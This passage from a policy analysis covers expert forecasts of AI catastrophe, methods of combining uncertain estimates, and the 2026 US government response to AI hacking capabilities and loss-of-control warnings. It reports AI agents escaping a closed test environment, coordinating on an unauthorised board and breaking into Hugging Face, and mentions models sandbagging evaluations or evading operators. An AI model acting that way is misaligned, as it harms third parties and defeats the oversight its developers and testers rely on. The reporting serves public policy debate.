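### How the question and the sample change the answer

The Delphi figures are far higher than the panel's 0.08% to 1% for the same year, but the two studies define "catastrophe" differently. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe in the Delphi study. In the institute's survey it would count only as the smaller event, which the experts gave a roughly 15% chance of happening by 2031. The Delphi estimates seem fairly close to that figure.

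The financial threshold may also be easier to reach than "catastrophe" suggests. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion but raised it after pilot testing showed that some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

The studies also summarise experts' answers differently. The institute reports medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If five experts give 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 20%. The choice matters here because the Delphi experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is.

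It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks into one probability, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their figures this way and did not ask for the combined chance.

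MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, says that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable". This relies too heavily on the number. Saeri and colleagues describe their own percentages as a summary of what experts believe, and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

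Expert estimates also depend on who answers. People who study AI risk have often chosen the subject because it worries them. Experts could nominate themselves for the Delphi study, and they rated only the risks in their own areas. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader quoted these figures from the tournament report in a comment on the institute's announcement. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This selection probably raised the experts' estimates, but nobody has measured by how much.

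The strongest evidence on how wording affects estimates comes from the public. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for the chance in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The blogger titotal quotes these results in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* and attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first numbers one has in mind.

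The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. It also can't show which answer is better, because someone thinking in percentages may rarely consider anything below 1%, while someone who has just read about lightning may start too low. Experts who have thought about the question for years are probably less easily swayed, as an employee of the institute argued in the comments, but the published test covered only the public.

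### How the forecasters have done so far

Events have now settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
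| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. However, the four results are far from independent, because all depended on language models improving faster than people expected.

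Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI may partly reflect a general expectation of fast technological change, which made them less accurate elsewhere. For example, they expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either.

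The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on long-term risk. Officials therefore cannot choose between worried and unworried forecasters' estimates of catastrophe by checking who has forecast best so far.

It does, however, give a reason to doubt the superforecasters' 0.38%. They gave that figure in 2022, when they expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The 2026 panel thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely as slow progress would. People who accept that link and underestimated progress should presumably raise their estimate of the risk. It is unclear by how much, because greater capability does not always lead to the harm people expect, as the biology trial suggested.

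### The argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to basing public policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe, though not to making such forecasts as research. They argue that a state should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. This matters most when a policy's burdens are large and uneven. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, for example, would fall heavily on the people and companies that benefit from open models.

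Narayanan and Kapoor then consider three ways to justify a probability. One is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for cars the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans or lose control of it.

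Another is deduction from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how AI and the institutions that govern it will develop. Some researchers estimate when AI will match humans by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but this approach is much shakier than the physics of asteroids and does not address loss of control.

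That leaves subjective probability, a number based on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think even a good forecasting record would not justify trusting such a number for AI extinction, because no past forecast resembles it closely enough. A record of predicting elections well, for example, would not make someone's prediction of an alien landing credible. Extinction forecasts also take too long to check, and nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one.

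Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scores barely detect forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Suppose also that the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably showing which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

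This overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and if all the questions concerned events with a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. A simpler check would use 300 unrelated events. If someone gives each a 1% chance and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because a true 1% chance would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Researchers could therefore test whether people exaggerate rare risks in general. But a good record on rare floods and coups wouldn't show that someone could judge the risk of human extinction from AI, so the argument depends mainly on the lack of similar cases.

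Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some in the AI safety community treat a high estimate as a sign of commitment. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range.

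They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They see more use for forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects, if the questions are clear and meaningful. As a warning, they cite a forecast on the website Metaculus of a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think is weak evidence even about whether AI will replace workers.

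The argument is strongest for loss of control, which has no past cases or accepted theory. It is weaker for misuse, where experts can start from records of real crimes, such as cyberattacks, and judge how AI would change each step, much as Rasmussen's team did for reactors.

### Two replies

Supporters of forecasting reply that officials cannot avoid judging the risk, because a minister who leaves a model unrestricted is implicitly judging the danger small enough to accept. If she only calls a catastrophe "unlikely", she may not notice that her adviser disagrees. Giving a probability would expose the disagreement and let people see whether she changes her mind when new evidence arrives.

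With numerical probabilities, governments can also use near-term events to test views about a distant risk. Suppose one adviser gives a 2% chance that an AI-enabled attack will shut down the national grid by 2028, and another gives 40%. If the attack happens, it favours the second adviser's view by 20 to 1. If it doesn't, that favours the first adviser's view by only about 1.6 to 1 (98% against 60%). This works only where worried and unworried people disagree about near-term events. According to a passage from the 2022 tournament's report, quoted by a commenter, the two groups largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions, so most near-term events will not settle their dispute.

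This reply seems right about the value of writing estimates down, but it does not fully answer the point about legitimacy. Although a clear record of a minister's guess helps people hold her to account later, it does not give a company a good reason to accept a costly restriction now.

The other reply is that unreliable estimates also undermine reassurance. A reader commenting on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor asked how they could distrust all estimates of the risk and still say that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader suggested choosing policies that are worthwhile whether the risk is high or negligible. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who want to restrict freedom must carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable argument against imposing a ban, but it is not evidence that a ban would make things worse. The burden should also be lighter for less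 restrictive policies, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents.

Officials can often make a decision without agreeing on the exact probability. Suppose a policy is justified if the chance of human extinction from AI this century is above 0.1%. Judging by their 2022 estimates, the median expert and the median superforecaster would both support it, although those estimates differ by a factor of eight. If the threshold were 1%, they would disagree, and officials would need a reason to prefer one group.

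Another commenter on the essay pointed out that even a reliable probability would not be enough, because an official also needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk. In the Delphi study, the experts' average probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective measures. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined a different set, and an official cannot tell which policies would produce the improvement.

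### Showing ignorance separately

The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% could mean that there is strong evidence against an AI catastrophe, or that there is little evidence either way and the forecaster chose a low number. Lohn (2026) proposes a way to tell these apart in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

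Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side has a star, and at most 4/6, because two are blank. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility. The gap between them, 3/6, represents your uncertainty about the three unseen sides. You could estimate the chance at one in three, the share among the sides you have seen, but that single figure would not show this uncertainty.

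An expert's view of AI catastrophe can be expressed as three numbers that add up to 100%: the weight of evidence for a catastrophe, the weight of evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn calculates an ordinary probability by dividing the weight of evidence for a catastrophe by the combined weight for and against. An expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%, and so does one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A survey that asks only for a probability would record the same answer from both, even though the second expert has almost no evidence either way.

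Lohn then combines the views of two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. In the first case, the rest of each expert's view is ignorance. The combined evidence supports a catastrophe unless both experts' evidence fails, so Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. Neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, so Plausibility is 100%.

Now suppose that the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against a catastrophe. The experts agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. The other 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 3 ÷ 71 = 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance. Lohn also considers an analyst who makes the same assumption but trusts each expert only 30%, counting 70% of each view as ignorance.

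| How the analyst treats the rest of each view | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| As evidence against (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| As evidence against (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |
| As evidence against, trusting each expert 30% (Dempster's rule) | 7.8% | 58% |

The same 15% and 20% can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. This supports Lohn's advice to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. These questions take almost no effort and might show where people disagree. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, a worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that the two groups could in principle see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it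 and how much they do not know.

The combined numbers deserve more caution because both rules in the table assume that the experts are independent. If 20 independent experts each had 15% evidence for a catastrophe and were otherwise ignorant, the combined Belief would be 96% (1 − 0.85^20). Real AI experts mostly read the same test results and papers, so combining their judgements this way would count the same evidence many times. For such cases Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. For the two experts whom the analyst trusts only 30%, it gives a Belief of 5.2% rather than 7.8%.

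Plausibility could also mislead a minister, because it is close to 100% for any claim with little evidence against it. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large" figures might lead to more aggressive policy. He also accepts that his method still tries to quantify what nobody can know, and that the different rules can give strange results. The method is a better way to describe uncertainty, but it does not provide the missing evidence.

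### International reports

Governments have also commissioned summaries of the evidence that do not depend on a single number. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Independent experts wrote the text, and an advisory panel nominated by about thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations commented on drafts. The report does not recommend particular policies.

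The International AI Safety Report describes experts' disagreement about AI catastrophe in words and gives no probability of its own. The first full edition, in January 2025, said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. This avoids false precision, and governments may trust the process more because they helped choose the panel. But a reader cannot tell how many experts hold each view or whether "likely" means 20% or 80%.

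This limits how much the report can help with the "evidence dilemma" it describes. An official needs at least a rough idea of the odds to decide whether acting too early or too late would be worse. The report could keep its descriptions and add each expert's range and reasons, as the NRC did for reactors in NUREG-1150, without averaging the ranges into one figure.

The UN General Assembly established a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and are to summarise existing research each year in a way that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. An official who needs a probability will therefore probably have to keep getting it from surveys like those above.

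## The US federal government: cyber thresholds and warnings of loss of control

In the first half of 2026 the US government learned how well the newest AI models could break into computers. From July, many of the people who build such models warned that humans might lose control of their successors. Officials responded to the hacking ability with an executive order and by holding back particular models, while President Donald Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The record of who decided what only partly supports the impression that the government acted on measurements and ignored expert judgement.

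### A mandate for "demonstrable risks"

The federal office that tests AI models began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

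The statement does not define "demonstrable", but its examples suggest it means dangers that a tester can examine in an existing model. A tester can show that a model exploits a software flaw, but nobody can show in the same way that a future model will escape human control. The words "such as" leave the list open, so CAISI's staff could argue for studying loss of control, though the mandate gives them little support.

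The mandate's wording is also less strict than it sounds, because it allows some judgement about what harm a capability would cause. It lists biosecurity, even though nobody has demonstrated an AI-assisted epidemic and the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices.

One of CAISI's tasks is closely related to the risk of loss of control. The office must look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but the statement mentions this only for adversaries' AI systems, even though a hidden tendency would be just as hard to find in American models.

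FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a typical product of the mandate. Scale AI, a company that builds tests, worked with the office on 600 questions about chemistry, a subject the government chose, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. An agency can use these results to compare models, but not to estimate how many more people could make a chemical weapon with their help.

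### A classified threshold

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic had told his administration about Mythos, its most powerful model. Much of the order concerns defence. For example, the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. Section 3 covers new AI models, and the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) answers the main questions as follows:

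| Question | Answer in section 3 |
|---|---|
| What do agencies measure? | Advanced cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmarking process |
| Who designs the process? | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, with others, within 60 days |
| Who decides that a model is a "covered frontier model"? | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
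| What happens to a covered model? | Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners" |
| Can the government refuse permission? | Section 3 authorises no compulsory licence, clearance or permit |

The order is slightly unclear about who sets the threshold. It requires the agencies to determine the point at which a model becomes "covered", then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets this as making one person responsible for both setting and applying the standard.

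A developer might plan to give a new model to several banks on 1 April so that they can repair their systems before criminals get similar tools. It can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA director decides that it is, the developer can let agencies examine the model from 2 March and work with them to choose the banks. If the agencies find something alarming on 20 March, they can try to persuade the developer to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to require a delay. The developer can also decline to take part.

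The threshold depends entirely on hacking skill, so a model with ordinary hacking skill and an unusual tendency to evade its operators would fall below it. Someone at the NSA must still judge what level of skill would endanger banks or power stations, so the order relies on expert judgement that the public cannot inspect.

Secrecy has some justification. Developers could train a model to do well on a published test, or to do badly on it and avoid the designation. Attackers might also use a published threshold to decide which models to steal. But outsiders cannot check a secret threshold for the kind of mistake that Lewis's reviewers found in the reactor study.

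The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, examine the standard while officials keep the final decision. Staff at these centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Their review would probably catch some technical errors, though the centres would be more independent of the companies than of the Defense Department, which already employs them and includes the NSA. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order does not say who qualifies.

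The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further gaps. The review period may be too short to find a problem, and the order provides no new money. Federal systems that hold sensitive details of the best models also become a target for spies. The service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order still required national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "controllable". That requirement protects the government as a customer but does not cover what developers do with models inside their own companies.

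### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The agencies had until 1 August to design the benchmark. By then the administration had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order's promise not to create a licensing system did not prevent this, because it limits only what section 3 authorises and leaves other legal powers in place.

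CAISI's measurements seem to have had little influence. It apparently tested the restricted Anthropic model days before the model went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Politico named seven officials in the first discussions, and none came from CAISI. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

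This account relies partly on unnamed sources. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and may have influenced people who never said so. The administration could settle the question by publishing the test results and its reasons. Instead, in June it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, though in July NIST posted a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that CAISI had carried out with its British counterpart. According to the assessment, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

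The office was also losing its leaders. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain the departures and the missing reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

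On 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, so CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By 8 November it still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. This could give the testers more influence and perhaps more money, but it could also make inconvenient findings easier to soften.

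The Associated Press puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at $15 million for 2026, just over one-sixth of the British figure, because it includes half of a two-year loan. By either estimate, the United States spends much less than the United Kingdom on testing the leading models, even though it produces them.

### What happened at Hugging Face

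In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

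OpenAI said the breach occurred during an evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A sceptic can therefore describe it as a hacking test with poor containment. Someone more worried can reply that the containment was supposed to hold and that nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the two sides disagree about what those facts imply for more capable models.

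To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an official sees a 1% chance of a disastrous loss of control within ten years, and thinks a breach like this would be 80% likely in a world heading for such a disaster. If careless testing would make the breach 50% likely in a safe world too, it should raise her estimate of the risk to about 1.6%. If she thinks it would be only 10% likely in a safe world, her estimate should rise to about 7.5%. No capability test measures how likely the breach would be in a safe world, so she would have to ask people who know how developers build and run these test environments.

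### Warnings from inside the companies

Later in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to establish international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. If each generation speeds up work on the next, people may have less time to test each one.

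On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts that drew more than 150 million views. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". He later told CBS News that people could not simply unplug such a system, because it might have copied itself to other computers. Days later a colleague, Joe Benton, announced that he had also resigned. Benton said a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

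The Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s going to be fine’* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), backed Coxon's concern. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with an essay calling for a global slowdown. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one in July could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him and delayed the company's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, wrote that "Dario is right".

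Only Hubinger gave both a probability and a time period. His estimate is more than three times the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 tournament, and it covers a much shorter time. He knows the latest models much better than those forecasters did, but he also chose a career in preventing this outcome, so his estimate cannot represent expert opinion as a whole.

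Amodei's warning has a date but no probability. If no such takeover has happened by September 2027, he could still say that agents had been capable of one. Developers could test part of his claim sooner by measuring how many simulated computers a group of agents can hijack and keep under its control. Predicting whether anyone would release such a group, or whether it would attack unprompted, would still require judgement.

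### The president's reply and the case for doubt

Trump said on 10 September, when asked, that he was not concerned that AI could lead to human extinction, but that he was worried about what would happen if the United States failed to win the AI race. Four days later he wrote that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. He blamed a conspiracy that he said pleased only China.

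Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, was milder. He told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of fears about lost jobs and human extinction, and that Coxon's "well-written tweet" had combined these fears. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) reports that he expected market forces, industry cooperation and contact with the government to reduce the harms.

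Sacks said he would support any company that slowed down because its unreleased models frightened it, but that no company needed the government's permission to do so. He objected to suspending antitrust law, which would let the companies form a cartel, and to replacing product liability with a regulatory approval process. He argued that a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face huge lawsuits, which gave it a selfish reason to want both a slower race and official approval. He also called Coxon's warning part of a coordinated media operation to frighten the public into accepting regulation. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new wave of fear.

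It is reasonable to question executives' motives, because large companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, and officials should examine any request for an antitrust exemption carefully. But commercial self-interest explains the employees' behaviour less well. Coxon and Benton gave up their jobs, and Hubinger publicly admitted that his employer had no plan for the problem he was hired to solve. People with a commercial interest can also be right, so officials would learn more by asking Amodei for the evidence behind his figure of 6 to 12 months than by settling whether he was sincere.

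A developer that slows down alone also achieves less than Sacks implies. If it pauses for six months while its rivals continue, one of them may build the dangerous system almost as soon. This is why the employees asked for an international arrangement.

The House speaker, Mike Johnson, objected that an American pause would let China overtake the United States. Khanna's letter says that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind. If so, a longer pause than that, without an agreement with China, could give up the American lead and leave the risk in place. The strength of the objection depends on whether China would agree to pause and whether each side could verify the other's compliance. Sanger and Volz note in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that many computer scientists also think the warnings are exaggerated. The sceptics are right that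 nobody has measured the chance of extinction, but this does not show that the chance is small.

### Disagreement within the government

A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most concerned in the administration about AI progress running out of control, though most of their colleagues wanted to speed it up. In public, the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke of balancing innovation with security and keeping the technology away from adversaries, but he did not directly address the escaped agents.

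Michael Garcia, a policy official at CISA until June, told Sanger and Volz that "there is a fear of getting ahead of the president". Technology executives would call Trump when they heard of a policy they disliked, he said, and the policy would be changed or dropped. So an official could take the warnings seriously and still have good reason to say nothing.

Members of Congress had more freedom. As early as June, Republican senator Jim Banks urged federal agencies to evaluate AI systems that can improve themselves without human oversight, according to Leodex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, worked with Democrats on a bill to address the most catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further. MeriTalk's *Cantwell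 Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that she wants NIST to write standards for loss of human control, agents that escape their test environments, weapons and cyberattacks. She also proposed a direct line to China for AI emergencies.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Two weeks after his "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six technology companies. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their AI systems can do, with dedicated teams to run them. According to iDNES.cz's *Trump vytvořil jednotku pro super inteligenci, povede ji šéf tajných služeb Clayton*, they also promised to work with outside auditors and to create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it has no legal force. By November the administration had not explained how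 it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

The Accord may still matter in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what is considered reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. If an AI agent caused serious damage, a lawyer could ask why its developer lacked the controls that six competitors had promised. Such a case would rely on product liability, the mechanism Sacks prefers, but could be brought only after the damage had occurred.

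On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office; and Michael. They report to the president and Wiles. According to ANI's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*, the force's main task is to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It will also deal with consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure on the government's behalf.

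The White House has since said that Trump commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the clearest sign that he has asked for expert judgement. Sacks, who co-chairs the council, had already dismissed Coxon's warning. The report could still be useful if the council consults people who disagree with him and publishes their estimates and reasons separately, as the NRC did in NUREG-1150.

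### Did Washington act on measurements?

Some evidence suggests that it did. A model's hacking ability prompted the June order and led the administration to show interest in discussing AI guardrails with China during Trump's visit to Beijing in the spring. Officials who wanted a threshold for hacking could ask the NSA to build one, but the government had no comparable test of loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted in June that measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control did not yet exist.

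However, the US government gave CAISI, the office that measures AI capabilities, only a marginal role in its decisions, stopped most of the office's public reports and went months without appointing a permanent head. A government guided by measurements would presumably have strengthened that office. Officials seem to have reacted to the news that a model was very good at hacking, then decided what to do through political bargaining.

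The Hugging Face breach fits even less well. It happened to a real company, and Trump dismissed the danger less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. He could have accepted it as a serious failure while rejecting the prediction of human extinction, but his posts did not separate the two. The Accord came after another warning rather than a new test result, and the Associated Press places Coxon's resignation at the start of a series of changes in Trump's policy. The summit with China's president also fell in those two weeks, so the order of events cannot establish which of them changed his position.

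Trump also relies on a forecast of his own, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS", which no benchmark supports. Analysts can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, but they must judge whether a lead of a few months would bring lasting power. The administration accepted this uncertain prediction while rejecting another.

The US government has sometimes acted on a remote danger without strong evidence. Sanger and Volz recall Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of September 2001, which held that the government had to act on even a small chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon. The comparison with AI has limits, because the attacks had just killed thousands of people and the enemy was foreign. Slowing AI would mean restricting some of America's most valuable companies over a danger that has not killed anyone.

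Anthropic, the source of several of the warnings, was also in a dispute with the administration. The company had asked for extra safeguards on military use of its models. The Defense Department refused and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Michael, who helped lead the failed negotiations, was unlikely to be persuaded by a former Anthropic employee. Critics also linked Burns's removal to hostility towards the company. But the dispute does not explain why the administration delayed an OpenAI model, or why Trump rejected the same warning when Altman and Musk supported it.

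The government's response seems to depend more on how burdensome an action would be than on the type of evidence. A voluntary 30-day inspection and a set of unenforced promises both place little burden on developers. Trump thought a slowdown could lose the country its lead, and he refused one despite both the breach and the warnings. The restrictions on Mythos and Fable are the main exception, since they placed a heavy burden on Anthropic, but they applied to particular models rather than to the pace of the whole industry.

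### The bills in Congress

The main proposed federal law is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Two co-sponsors treated an observed event as a reason to act on a danger that might grow. In a press release from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican, cited that week's news of an AI system breaking out of its developer's test environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, later sought to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

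The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). With chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, a developer would need about 13,000 of them running for three months. The amount of computation is easier to verify than a model's abilities, and a developer knows before training starts whether the law would apply. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and two models trained with the same amount of computation may behave very differently.

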